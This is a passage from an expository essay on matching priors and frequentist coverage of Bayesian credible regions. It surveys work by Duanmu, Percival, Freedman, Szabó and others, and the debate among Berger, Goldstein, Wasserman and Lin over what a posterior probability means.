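These methods all aim at first-order matching. Duanmu, Roy and Smith (2020), in *Existence of matching priors on compact spaces*, ask when an exact matching prior exists. They fix one level, such as 95%, and a rule for turning a posterior into a region with that posterior probability. A prior matches if the region's coverage is at least that level at every parameter value.

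Their theorem requires the parameter space to be compact, which for real parameters means closed and bounded. It also requires that, for each θ, the probability that the region excludes θ varies continuously with the data and the prior together. This probability can lie between 0 and 1 because the regions may be random. The distance between two priors is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one prior into the other.

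Why such a theorem can hold is easiest to see when θ has finitely many possible values, a case that Ulrich Müller and Andriy Norets settled in 2016. We start from any prior and compute the coverage at each value. Wherever coverage falls short of 95%, we add the shortfall to that value's prior weight, then rescale the weights to total 1. If the new prior depends continuously on the old one, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a prior that this step leaves unchanged.

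Suppose coverage fell below 95% somewhere under that prior. For the weights to stay the same after rescaling, each would have to be proportional to the shortfall at its parameter value, so only values with coverage below 95% would have any weight. Coverage averaged over the prior would then be below 95%, but it is exactly 95%, so coverage must be at least 95% everywhere. Duanmu and colleagues extend the existence result to compact spaces using nonstandard analysis, a branch of logic that lets them treat a continuous space as if it were finite.

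The usual credible regions fail the continuity condition. Suppose a posterior spreads most of its probability over the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 and the rest below −10 and above 10. As the outer share passes 5%, the 95% ball around the mean jumps from a radius of about 0.1 to more than 10. Highest-density regions and quantiles can jump too. Duanmu and colleagues fix this by including points near the ball's edge with a probability that falls gradually from 1 to 0, and by averaging over slightly different credibility levels. The new regions can be made arbitrarily close to ordinary credible balls, and under smoothness conditions on the model they have an exact matching prior.

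This is consistent with the failure of matching for counts, because coverage may now exceed the stated level. Duanmu and colleagues give the example of one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The prior puts probability 1/2 on θ = 0.05 and 1/2 on θ = 0.95. After tails the region contains every θ below 0.95, and after heads it contains every θ above 0.05. Each region has posterior probability 95%, and coverage is at least 95% for every θ. By the averaging identity, coverage can exceed 95% only where the prior has no mass, and here it is 100% for every θ strictly between 0.05 and 0.95.

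A 90% region of the same form would need a different prior, with its mass at 0.1 and 0.9. Like some least favourable priors, these priors put all their mass on two points and don't describe anyone's beliefs. Here the points also depend on the chosen confidence level.

The theorem does not provide a way to find the prior either. One can repeat the fixed-point step and hope that it converges. Duanmu and colleagues did this for the coin toss on a grid of 500 values of θ, and after 25 rounds the lowest coverage was about 94.9%. They also proved that a similar sequence of priors converges to an exact solution in this example. They ran the iteration for up to five tosses and quickly found approximately matching priors, but from three tosses on the pattern changed, possibly because convergence was slower. They leave open how to find an algorithm with a guaranteed bound on its error. In a model with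 21 unknowns, even checking the coverage over a grid would be infeasible.

### A matching prior for estimated covariances

Scientists can sometimes match Bayesian and frequentist coverage approximately by tuning a single number in the prior. *Matching Bayesian and frequentist coverage probabilities* (Percival, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) does this for a common problem in cosmology. Astronomers reduce a survey of the sky to n_d summary numbers, which they treat as normally distributed around the predictions of a model with n_θ parameters. To fit the model, they need the covariance matrix Σ of the summary numbers, which they often estimate from n_s simulated surveys.

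An estimated covariance matrix weights the data imperfectly, which makes the fitted parameters scatter more from one survey to the next. Earlier Bayesian analyses used a prior proportional to |Σ|^(−(n_d+1)/2), where |Σ| is the determinant of the true covariance matrix, and the resulting posterior does not properly reflect this extra scatter. For 450 summary numbers, 650 simulations and three parameters, the formulas of Percival and colleagues give an average posterior variance only about 1% larger than if Σ were known, but the actual variance of the estimates is 3.3 times as large. A 95% interval for one parameter would then contain the true value only about 72% of the time. With 4,500 simulations, the extra variance would be only 11%.

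Percival and colleagues keep the flat prior on the means and change the power of |Σ|:

π(μ, Σ) ∝ |Σ|^(−(m − n_s + n_d + 1)/2).

They choose m so that the average posterior covariance of the parameters equals the covariance of the estimates around the truth over repeated surveys. Let A be the factor by which having to estimate Σ inflates the variance of the parameter estimates, which is 3.3 in the example. With d = n_s − n_d, it is approximately

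A = 1 + (n_d − n_θ)(d − 2) / [(d − 1)(d − 4)],

and the solution is

m = n_θ + 3 + (n_s − 2)/A.

In the example m is about 204, and the power of |Σ| changes from −225.5 to about −2.6.

To test the prior, they simulated 1,000 data sets of 450 numbers, modelled on five years of the Dark Energy Survey, and fitted the density of matter, the strength of its clustering and the behaviour of dark energy. The 68% and 95% credible regions contained the true cosmology in about 68% and 95% of the data sets. This is a good result because the derivation assumes that predictions are linear in the parameters, and here they were not.

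The matching covers only the average width of the posterior, not its quantiles, and it can fail if one redefines the parameters. The prior also depends on the number of simulations, so an astronomer who runs more of them to learn about Σ has to change her prior for Σ. Percival and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the idea of a prior as a state of knowledge. They also found that rescaling the covariance matrix in a normal likelihood gave coverage close to 68% and 95%. Their prior is therefore not essential for coverage, but it gives the posterior heavier tails, which matter when astronomers ask whether two surveys disagree.

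### Scoring priors by their predictions

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, propose judging priors in machine learning by how often their prediction intervals contain new observations. The models they consider often have more parameters than observations, so the data are unlikely to outweigh the prior. They regard a posterior as a weighted collection of models and don't accept its spread as a measure of uncertainty until someone has checked its coverage.

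They define three scores for a prior, each based on the coverage of new observations after training on a particular data set. The first averages this coverage over all the training sets that might have arisen, and the second takes the worst case. The third is the probability of drawing a training set for which coverage reaches the target.

The worst-case score is too strict to be useful in ordinary models. In a regression with normal errors and a normal prior, some possible training set would put the predictions arbitrarily far from the truth, so every such prior scores zero. The other two scores are more sensible, but all three depend on the unknown distribution of the data. Melev and Kauermann suggest resampling the data or deriving lower bounds, but they leave the method for later work, so they do not yet have a procedure for choosing a prior by these scores.

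Their simulation shows how much the prior can affect coverage. They simulated 30 observations from a linear regression with error variance 4 and 20 coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compared 21 normal priors, each with variance 2 for every coefficient and centred at a whole number from −10 to 10. They constructed intervals to contain 90% of new observations. Averaged over ten repetitions, coverage was below 90% for every prior and fell to about 50% for the priors centred furthest from zero.

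The shortfall at zero is odd, because that prior has the right centre and more than enough variance, and a direct calculation shows that its intervals should cover at least 90% on average. Ten repetitions may be too few, or the numerical sampling may be inaccurate. The collapse at the extremes is expected, because 30 observations cannot correct a prior that is wrong by 10 in every coefficient.

Melev and Kauermann widen the intervals instead of changing the prior. They set aside 30 more observations and search for the narrowest intervals, measured by quantiles of the predictive distribution, that miss at most 10% of them. This restored 90% coverage for priors centred between −5 and 5. It did not for priors centred outside that range, because the observations lay so far into the tails of the predictive distribution that no samples reached them. The method also worked when they left out a relevant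 variable with coefficient 1, but not when the coefficient was 3.

A matching prior would have solved the original problem without extra data. If the error variance is known, a flat prior on the coefficients gives prediction intervals with exactly 90% coverage, whatever the true coefficients are. These intervals are wider than those from a well-centred prior, but they don't require knowing where to centre the prior. Held-out data are more valuable when the model is wrong or no matching prior is available.

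### Adjusting the posterior or its intervals

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, closely resembles this remedy but has a firmer guarantee. It scores each of m held-out observations by how badly the predictions fit it. If the held-out observations and a new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new observation's score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores. An interval just wide enough to cover k of the held-out observations therefore contains the new one with probability k/(m + 1), if no scores are tied.

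Intervals set to cover 27 of 30 held-out observations will cover a new observation 27/31, or 87%, of the time on average. Melev and Kauermann's rule does this if its search is fine enough. The conformal rule requires covering 28, which raises the average to 90.3%. This guarantee holds even if the prior and the model are wrong, although poor ones lead to wide intervals. It is an average over held-out sets, and the coverage after any particular set of 30 typically differs from the average by about five percentage points. It also does not hold separately for each kind of case, so intervals can be too short for unusual inputs and too long for ordinary ones.

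Held-out data cannot directly calibrate an interval for a parameter, because nobody observes the parameter's true value. An investigator can check whether a prediction interval contained the next observation, but cannot do the same for a regression coefficient. Calibrating parameter intervals therefore requires theory or simulation, and both need assumptions about how the data arise.

A matching prior gives a posterior, which provides intervals at every level and can be combined with a loss function to make decisions. Intervals adjusted one level at a time need not come from any single distribution. But no prior can correct a wrong model in large samples. Suppose an analyst assumes normal data with variance 1 when the variance is really 4. The nominal 95% interval for the mean is half as wide as it should be and covers the mean 67% of the time. Under any fixed smooth prior, coverage approaches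 this same value as the sample grows. The analyst has to correct the likelihood, the posterior or the interval instead.

*Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression* (Han, Kobayashi and Sugasawa, 2026) shows that a posterior's intervals may need a separate correction even when the posterior is centred on the right value. Quantile regression models a chosen quantile of an outcome, such as the 90th percentile of flight delays, as a linear function of other variables. Han and colleagues use a working likelihood with very heavy tails, so that extreme observations have little influence. This likelihood is not meant to describe the data accurately, and using it may cause the intercept to settle on the wrong value.

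To correct this, they take each set of slopes drawn from the posterior, compute the residuals, leave out extreme observations, and replace the intercept with the required quantile of the remaining residuals. The corrected posterior concentrates on the right coefficients, but its width shrinks faster than the sampling error of its centre. For typical coefficients, the coverage of its equal-tailed credible intervals therefore tends to zero. This holds for any fixed normal prior on the coefficients, so adjusting that prior would not help. Han and colleagues instead simulate the sampling distribution of the centre and build the intervals from that.

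### Infinitely many parameters

Coverage can also fail under a correct model when the unknown is a whole curve. Describing a curve exactly takes infinitely many numbers, and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies only to a fixed, finite number. Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, found that the coverage of several kinds of posterior region tends to be above the stated level, yet falls below any positive number at infinitely many sample sizes. This happens with probability 1 for curves drawn from the prior.

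In *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, Freedman (1999) explains the result in a simpler model. The data are Y_i = β_i + ε_i for i = 1, 2, ..., where the errors ε_i are normal with variance 1/n. Under the prior, the β_i are independent and normal with mean 0 and variances such as 1/i². Let T be the squared distance between β and its posterior mean. A credible ball contains every β for which T is below some bound.

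In large samples the posterior distribution of T is approximately normal, with some mean C and variance D. Now fix β and let the data vary. For prior variances 1/i², Freedman's integrals give a sampling variance of only 7D/8. The other eighth has become bias, which shifts T by U√(D/8). The number U depends on β and n, and for β drawn from the prior it is approximately standard normal. The coverage of the 95% ball is therefore about

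Φ((1.645 − 0.354U)/0.935).

Coverage is 96% when U = 0, 84% when U = 2 and 60% when U = 4. Its average over the prior is still 95%, as it must be for a proper prior. But for almost every fixed β, U takes arbitrarily large values as n grows, so coverage is close to zero at some sample sizes.

However, at any given large n, U exceeds 2 for only about 2% of curves typical of the prior, and it changes so slowly with n that values above 4 are very rare at realistic sample sizes. Freedman still advises anyone who wants frequentist coverage in such a model to compute it. He gives the same advice when the number of parameters is finite but large relative to the sample size.

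The damage is much greater when the true curve is rougher than the prior suggests. Suppose the prior variances are 1/i³ but the true squared coefficients are 1/i². At n = 1,000, the squared radius of the 95% credible ball is about 0.02, while the squared distance from its centre to the truth is typically about 0.09. The ball almost never contains the truth, and the relative gap widens with more data.

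The opposite error, using a prior rougher than the truth, is safer. If the true squared coefficients are 1/i³ and the prior variances are 1/i², coverage at n = 1,000 is close to 100%, but the ball has about twice the radius that the smoother prior would give. Statisticians call this undersmoothing, and it is another choice of prior that gives up accuracy for coverage. Undersmoothing requires knowing how smooth the truth is, which statisticians rarely do.

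Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, study the usual practice of estimating a curve's smoothness from the data. They use priors with variances i^(−1−2α), where a larger α means a smoother curve, and pick the α that makes the observed data most probable. The posterior mean is then close to the best possible estimate over a wide range of smoothness, but the credible balls fail completely for some curves.

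To construct such a curve, they set long runs of coefficients to zero, with ordinary coefficients before and after each run. In a sample of size n, noise hides the signal beyond some coefficient. If that point falls at the end of a run of zeros, the curve looks smoother than it is. The estimated α is then too large, the ball is too small, and coverage tends to zero along a sequence of such sample sizes.

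No other method can avoid the problem entirely. Mark Low showed in 1997 that confidence sets cannot, in general, have guaranteed coverage over curves of very different smoothness and also be as small as possible for the smooth ones. To get both, a method has to assume something about the coefficients that the data cannot reveal.

Szabó and colleagues assume a "polished tail". From some point N₀ on, the total of all squared coefficients beyond N may be at most a constant L₀ times the total in the block from N to ρN, for example from N to 2N:

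Σ_{i≥N} θ_i² ≤ L₀ Σ_{N≤i≤ρN} θ_i² for every N ≥ N₀.

This rules out long gaps followed by a return of the signal. Multiplying the credible ball's radius by a large enough constant makes its coverage tend to 1 uniformly over all such curves, and the radius still shrinks at about the best possible rate. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) extends the approach to a broader class of models under a similar condition.

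Enlarging the ball is only a partial repair. Coverage tends to 1 and not to 95%, so the ball's posterior probability no longer matches how often it contains the truth. The enlargement may also be impractical. When the largest α allowed grows slowly with n, Szabó and colleagues show that a factor of 24 raised to the power of that largest α is sufficient in the simplest case. Smaller factors may work, but the theorem does not show that they do.

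The data also cannot show whether the condition holds, because it concerns coefficients hidden by the noise. Szabó and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare, because excluding them barely makes estimation easier and because each of their priors gives probability 1 to curves that satisfy the condition for some N₀. Anyone who believes one of these priors therefore already accepts the condition. A statistician who chose the prior for its performance cannot use that argument and needs an independent reason to think that the true curve has a polished tail.

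## What the posterior probability means when the prior is not a belief

For someone who believes her prior, a 95% credible interval is one on which she would now bet at 19 to 1. A statistician who chose the prior for its coverage or risk needs another interpretation of the 95%. Much of the argument over what that interpretation could be took place in one issue of the journal *Bayesian Analysis*, where Berger defended objective priors and Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, defended the subjective approach.

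### What the subjective reading requires

Goldstein compares two experiments. Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and Harry says he can foresee the flips of a fair coin. Each is right in nine of ten trials. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the likelihood is the same for both, so the Jeffreys prior gives the same posterior, in which p exceeds 1/2 with probability 99.6%. Yet Goldstein is fairly convinced by Joan and not at all by Harry.

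A subjective prior can express the difference. Suppose someone gives Joan an even chance of having some skill and Harry one chance in 1,000, and considers a skilled person's success rate equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1. Nine correct answers out of ten are then 18.5 times as probable from a skilled person as from a guesser, so the probability of skill rises to 95% for Joan and 1.8% for Harry.

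On this reading, the prior must follow certain rules. A person has one joint distribution for everything she is uncertain about, and her distribution for any function of the unknowns follows from it. She has it before the experiment and changes it only by conditioning on what she learns. It does not depend on how anyone will score her estimate or on the design of the experiment, since a decision to test Harry with 10,000 flips instead of ten is no evidence about Harry. These rules do not determine which distribution is right, so another person may start with a different one.

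Priors chosen for performance break every one of these rules except the last. The Jeffreys prior for a signal depended on the detector's shielding, and matching priors depended on the parameter of interest. The minimax prior for a proportion depended on the loss function and the number of trials.

Berger answers that working subjectivists break the rules too. An expert can supply only a few features of a prior, and the analyst often fills in the rest with whatever family of distributions suits the model. The prior for the same θ then changes with the experiment, which Berger calls "clearly incoherent". He also describes a fuel-economy study with about 3,000 parameters, in which statistically sophisticated engineers at first gave priors that were much too narrow and almost never overlapped. More time and care could reduce these failures, but a matching prior would still depend on the design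 however long the analyst thought about θ.

### A device for producing confidence intervals

On the least ambitious reading, the posterior is a step in calculating a confidence interval. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, calls a Bayesian procedure objective if it has good frequency behaviour, and names such methods "Frequentist-Bayes". The 95% in a 95% interval is then the coverage of the method, not the probability that θ lies in that particular interval.

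Berger reports a case where this was all the user wanted. A psychiatrist named Mossman needed a confidence interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. That probability depends on three unknown proportions: how common the disease is, and how often the test is positive in people with and without it. Berger told him to give each proportion its Jeffreys prior, draw 10,000 sets of values from the posteriors, compute the probability for each set, and keep the middle 95%. Mossman, who was not a Bayesian and didn't have to become one to use the method, had it running on a spreadsheet within hours. In simulations with 20 observations for each proportion, the interval missed on each side between 2.2% and 2.9% of the time, against an ideal of 2.5%. In one of the settings, a standard interval based on log odds missed 0.04% of the time on one side and 4.4% on the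 other.

However, this reading gives meaning to much less than the whole posterior. Under an exactly matching prior, the posterior probability that a failure rate is below some fixed limit is uniformly distributed over repeated samples when the true rate equals the limit. It is therefore a P-value for the hypothesis that the rate is no higher than the limit, and a value of 3% measures how unusual the data would be if the true rate were at the limit.

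Something similar holds approximately for counts. *Calibrated Bayes* (Little, 2006) describes a trial in which one treatment succeeded 170 times and failed twice, while the other succeeded 162 times and failed nine times. With Jeffreys priors, the posterior probability that the first treatment has the lower success rate is 1.3%. The one-sided P-value is 1.6% by Pearson's test and 3.0% by Fisher's exact test. On Wasserman's reading, the 1.3% is another approximate P-value. A doctor who multiplied it by the harm of choosing the worse treatment would be treating it as a probability for the parameter, which Wasserman's reading does not justify.

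Sweeting sees a closer connection to belief. Intervals from a properly elicited prior would be calibrated over repeated use, and a matching prior keeps that property when no such prior is available. He prefers to call these priors "nonsubjective" because competing criteria can give different answers.

### Before and after seeing the interval

A subjectivist can also get something out of a confidence interval. In his reply to the commentators, Goldstein (2006), in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, supposes that someone has computed a 95% confidence interval and not yet told him what it is. His probability that it contains the true value is then 95%. This holds for anyone who accepts the model. A person with prior π gives the unseen interval the probability

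∫ C(θ) π(θ) dθ,

and if C(θ) is 0.95 at every θ, the integral is 0.95 for every π. An interval from somebody else's informative prior has no such property.

Goldstein's "key question" is whether and how to change the 95% on learning the actual interval. A person with a prior can answer it with Bayes' theorem. Suppose her prior for θ is N(0, 1) and the interval is x ± 1.96. Her probability that the interval contains θ rises from 95% to 99.4% if x = 0, but falls to 91% if x = 2 and to 48% if x = 4. Her revised probabilities average 95% over her predictive distribution for x.

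Now suppose her prior has standard deviation 10. Her probability is 95.1% after x = 4 and 94.7% after x = 20. She can keep the original 95% with almost no error, because her prior is nearly flat across the range of values consistent with the data. She needs at least a rough idea of her prior to know whether she can do this.

Sometimes the 95% cannot be the probability that the observed interval contains θ. If θ cannot be negative and x = −3, the interval runs from −4.96 to −1.04 and contains no possible value of θ. As a remedy, Wasserman proposed the narrowest intervals that have correct coverage and are always longer than the risk of the estimator. A flat prior cut off at zero also avoids impossible intervals, but with some loss of coverage. Goldstein accepts that analyses of this kind can sometimes roughly keep the 95% probability for an interval not yet seen while avoiding the worst surprises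 once it is seen.

He accepts them only for what he calls a limited analysis, where the problem is not important enough for a full treatment or the analyst lacks the skill or resources for one. In such cases they may be "second best but much better than nothing". He considers long-run properties irrelevant in a full analysis, where every judgement is carefully justified.

### A convention or a neutral report

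Berger wants the posterior to be more than a device. He lists four positions that people hold about objective Bayesian analysis:

1. Statistics should find a completely coherent objective method for learning from data, as Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes hoped.
2. Objective Bayesian analysis is the best way to synthesise and communicate the uncertainties in a specific scenario, though it may not be coherent more generally.
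3. It is a convention to adopt where a situation calls for objectivity.
4. It is a collection of ad hoc but useful methods.

He thinks the first is unattainable. The second is often attainable, and statisticians should aim for it when it is. For testing and model selection, the third is often the best they can hope for. He finds little disagreement about the fourth among Bayesians who have analysed much data.

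Berger treats probability as a primitive notion, the degree of belief of an individual or a group, and does not define it in terms of bets. He can therefore tell students that θ lies in a certain interval "with degree-of-belief probability 0.95", which he finds much easier to teach than coverage. When critics object that his priors change with the model and the question, he replies that objectivity exists only relative to a frame of reference, which includes both the model and the question.

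It is hard to say whose degree of belief this is. Two analysts who ask different questions about the same normally distributed data can report probabilities that no one person could consistently hold together. The third position avoids this problem because it makes a weaker claim, that laboratories' reports are comparable if they all use the same default prior, but agreement on a prior doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to believe the result.

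The word "objective" is also a problem. Goldstein would reserve it for conclusions that the evidence compels any reasonable person to share. He compares its use for default priors to a money-back guarantee with no refund, and suggests "formal Bayes" or "frequentist Bayes" instead. Berger agrees that no analysis is objective in a philosophical sense, but he keeps the word because no other would carry the same weight outside statistics. Goldstein seems right here, because the word gets that weight from a meaning that often doesn't apply to the method's conclusions.

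### An approximation to a weakly informed belief

A default prior might instead stand in for the belief of someone who knows little. In *Kinds of Bayesians*, Kass (2006) asked Berger and Goldstein whether anyone can interpret a default Bayesian inference as anything other than approximately subjective. He wrote that refusing to answer "seems like a cop-out". Kass takes subjectivism as the foundation and is content to use default priors. He considers coverage a good way to choose among them, but he would be reluctant to report a posterior probability unless the data dominated every relevant prior.

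Goldstein's answers are close to this. He says default analyses may approximate subjective ones when the data set is large or prior information is really weak, but analysts have to establish this in each application. Unless they do, no default prior has any special status. He has not seen a non-subjective meaning for default inference that makes sense to him, though he does not rule one out. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, likewise calls weakly informative priors essential in practice but warns against overstating their role.

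The engineer's waiting times show when this reading applies. After five waits, the matching prior and a flat one gave clearly different upper bounds on the failure rate. After a hundred waits totalling 200 hours, the two 95% bounds are 0.585 and 0.590 per hour. Kass could comfortably report the result from a hundred waits if other reasonable priors also agreed, but he would have good reason not to report the result from five.

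The main weakness of this reading is that it works best where the choice of prior matters least. Exact matching is most impressive in small samples, where it guarantees coverage, but the posterior there often approximates nobody's belief.

### Judging a prior together with its likelihood

On the subjective reading, a prior comes before any model of the measurements. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, argue that a prior's effects depend so heavily on the likelihood that nobody can judge the prior without it. For example, if 40 of 75 trials succeed, the posterior mean of the failure probability is 46.8% under a uniform prior and 46.7% under the Jeffreys prior. If all 75 succeed, the means are 1.3% and 0.66%. The choice of prior makes no practical difference in the first case, but in the second the uniform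 prior gives about twice as many expected failures as the Jeffreys prior.

Their main example is a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3. With a uniform prior on the true difference δ, the posterior probability that δ is positive is 99.2%. But the proportion of girls at birth is very stable, and most known differences between groups are half a percentage point or less. Gelman and colleagues therefore consider two other priors, both normal with mean zero. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

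| Prior for δ | Posterior mean, percentage points | Probability that δ is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8 | 99.2% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 | 64% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 | 53% |

The uniform prior is a strong assumption that differences of many points are plausible, even though it looks neutral. The same prior and sample size would be harmless in a study of differences of 5 points or more.

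Gelman and colleagues blame such failures of matching and reference priors on large-sample arguments that break down when the signal is weak, but that diagnosis does not fit this example. When an estimate is approximately normal with a known standard error, the uniform prior gives very nearly 95% coverage however small δ is. Setting aside how the comparison was chosen, the interval from 1.5 to 14.5 points is a valid confidence interval. The mistake is to read 99.2% as a reasonable degree of belief. The example is therefore strong evidence against treating a matching posterior as a neutral report, but it is no evidence against using one as a device for producing confidence intervals.

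Their own test for a prior is whether it could generate the kind of data we expect to see. One simulates parameter values from the prior, simulates data from those values, and checks whether the data look reasonable. This uses knowledge of the subject without requiring a complete record of anyone's beliefs. However, they also hold that a distribution may be suitable as a prior in one problem and not in another. If both problems concern the same unknown, the prior is part of a working model rather than simply a belief about that unknown, and the posterior probability is only as reliable as the model.

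### Calibrated Bayes

In calibrated Bayes, as Little defines it, inferences under a model should be Bayesian, while frequentist ideas can and should help to assess the model. The prior is part of the model, so it is open to assessment too. Draper (2006) supports such assessment in *Coherence and calibration* on the grounds that coherence alone cannot guarantee a good answer to a real question, since a coherent analyst can insert extremely strong prior information that turns out to be wrong.

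Little traces the approach to George Box and Donald Rubin. In 1980 Box wrote the joint probability of the data Y and parameter θ under a model M as

p(Y, θ | M) = p(Y | M) p(θ | Y, M).

Box used the second factor, the posterior, for inference. The first factor is the distribution of the data that the model and prior together predict. If the observed data are far out in its tail, the model or the prior is suspect. In 1984 Rubin proposed comparing the data with new data sets simulated from the posterior instead. Little quotes him as saying that applied statisticians should be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice".

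The two checks can give very different results. Suppose the prior for a normal mean is N(0, 1) and a single observation with variance 1 turns out to be 4. Box's check uses the predictive distribution before the data, N(0, 2), which gives a value of 4 or more a probability of only 0.2%, so it would flag a problem. Rubin's check uses the predictive distribution for a new observation after the data, N(2, 1.5), which raises that probability to 5%. Rubin's check is less likely to flag a problem because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it.

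The checks reveal less about priors chosen by performance. Under a flat prior, Box's p(Y | M) is not a probability distribution, and Rubin's check gives 50% whatever the value of x. Neither check can detect a problem with the prior, because a flat prior makes no testable prediction about x. The checks can still test the rest of the model, such as its assumptions about the spread of the data.

Little's own example does this. Seven normal measurements have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, but the experimenter knows that the true standard deviation σ is at least 1.5. The usual 95% interval, 1 ± 0.92, has exact coverage. But it is narrower than 1 ± 1.11, the interval if σ were exactly 1.5, and a larger σ should make the interval wider still. The prior 1/σ, restricted to values above 1.5, gives 1 ± 1.45. Little then finds that new data from this model would have a sample variance as low as the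 one observed 6.5% of the time. He regards this as low but not exceptional, so he keeps the model and prefers 1 ± 1.45.

On this reading, the 95% is a degree of belief conditional on a model that has survived attempts to show it wrong. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* recommends wider tests that use frequentist methods to evaluate the Bayesian procedure in realistic situations beyond those the model assumes. Little goes further than checking. He says on his website that the statistician chooses the model carefully so that the inferences have good frequency properties, which comes close to choosing a prior by its coverage.

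Little admits that the boundary between inference and checking is unclear, and asks how much an analyst may look at the data while building a model before the inference suffers. An analyst who replaces a prior after a failed check has not reached her final posterior by updating her original beliefs with the data. The final 95% posterior probability does not account for the models she tried and rejected, unless she also studies how the whole process of checking and revising performs.

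### Priors constrained by where they lead

The philosopher Hanti Lin suggests how a prior chosen for its consequences could still become a belief. In an abstract for a talk in the *Seminar on History and Philosophy of Science*, Lin compares choosing a prior to hiring an idealised Bayesian agent for a scientific project. The project leader wants to know which agent would serve the project best, and need not share the agent's opinions on the first day.

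Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, develops this idea into a theory of rational belief in which some norms apply directly to posteriors. Since conditioning ties each posterior to the prior, a norm on posteriors also limits which priors are acceptable. Lin's preferred norms require posteriors to converge to the truth as evidence accumulates. In *Convergence to the Truth* (2024), he traces the wider tradition of judging methods this way to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce.

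His simplest example asks whether all ravens are black, on the assumption that a counterexample, if there is one, would eventually turn up. Let p* be the prior probability that all are black, and p_k the probability that the first non-black raven is the k-th one observed. After n black ravens, the posterior probability that all are black is

p* / (p* + p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …).

If p* is positive and all these probabilities add up to 1, the remaining sum shrinks to zero and the posterior tends to 1. If p* is zero, the posterior stays at zero. Lin's norm rules out such a prior, but coherence in de Finetti's sense allows it.

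The norm has more force when the unknown is a whole curve. Lin uses a 1998 theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about priors on step functions with 2^k equal pieces, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the prior covers each model fully, the posterior will concentrate around the true curve, whatever it is, only if the prior probability of model k falls faster than 1/k!. Lin sees this as a justification of Ockham's razor that neither subjective nor objective Bayesians can provide. But he describes objective Bayesians as wanting priors as flat as possible, which does not fit Berger or Bernardo, who choose priors by other criteria.

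Lin's norm also differs from the older convergence theorems because it requires convergence in every possibility that the background assumptions leave open. The theorems show only that a Bayesian gives probability 1 to her own eventual success. The difference is like that between coverage at each θ and coverage averaged over the prior. Gordon Belot objected in *Bayesian Orgulity* that such theorems make a kind of arrogance rationally mandatory.

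One might object that a person who already has a prior can't exchange it for one that performs better without new evidence, since that would break the rule of conditioning. Lin replies that the same argument would rule out almost every norm on priors beyond coherence, and that people need not begin with an opinion about everything. Someone with no credence yet about ravens can consider where each candidate prior would lead, and then adopt one as her own. If this is right, she can choose a prior for its results and still believe it, provided that she keeps one prior for each unknown, which a convergence norm allows but matching often does not.

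Convergence puts very little constraint on the posterior given the data in hand. Suppose p* = 0.1. If the other probabilities are p_k = 0.9/2^k, the posterior after ten black ravens is 99%. If they are 0.9/(k(k + 1)), it is 55%, and it reaches 99% only after about a thousand. Both priors satisfy the norm. Lin argues that the long run matters as a thought experiment, in which we judge what someone with a huge data set ought to believe and use conditioning to work back to what we ought to believe now. In this example, the long-run judgement does little to narrow down the present posterior.

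Convergence does not guarantee coverage either. When the true curve was rougher than the prior suggested, the posterior still converged to it, but the 95% credible balls almost never contained it. And in a regular model with one parameter, the posterior converges under every smooth positive prior, so requiring convergence gives no reason to choose between a flat prior and the Jeffreys prior. Lin suggests requiring the highest standard of convergence that a problem allows, perhaps including its speed, but leaves open how to rank the standards. If accurate coverage were one of them, the choice of prior would again depend on the design of the experiment, and the prior would be hard to hold as a belief about θ.

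## The argument from long-run success and the subjectivist reply

Wasserman's case for coverage does not depend on settling what a posterior probability means. He presents it as a short play about a physicist, Pennypacker, who for years paid a statistician named van Nostrand to analyse his data. For each problem, van Nostrand questioned him closely, chose a model and a prior, and produced a coherent 95% interval. Physicists later measured the same quantities very precisely and found that only 3% of the thousands of intervals contained the true values. Pennypacker lost his Nobel Prize. Van Nostrand answers his complaint by saying that he "guaranteed coherence not coverage".

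The argument behind the play has three premises:

1. Coherence does not make a person's intervals right, since her betting rates can be consistent with one another and all be badly wrong.
2. A scientist who publishes 95% intervals on many unrelated problems wants about 95% of them to contain the truth.
3. In some problems nobody can have both, and the choice is between subjective analyses with poor coverage and analyses with good coverage that ignore subjective input.

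Wasserman would choose good coverage in those problems and thinks the other choice would be hard to defend. He regards coverage as a minimum requirement and would add others. Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agrees that it would be strange not to care at all about long-run performance. But he considers coverage very desirable rather than necessary, because in some problems guaranteeing it forces a silly answer for some data sets.

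Some subjectivists doubt that long-run frequency is a clear idea. Kadane (2006), in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, calls the frequency account circular because it defines probability using independent events and independence using probability. He adds that judging events to be independent is itself subjective. Wasserman answers that physicists can watch trillions of identically prepared electrons pass through a magnet and see half of them come out with each spin. He says an infinite random sequence is an idealisation, but so is a perfectly coherent person. Kadane's objection does little to weaken the play's argument, since counting how many of Pennypacker's intervals were right takes no theory of probability, but it matters more for the promise that another method will do better on the next thousand.

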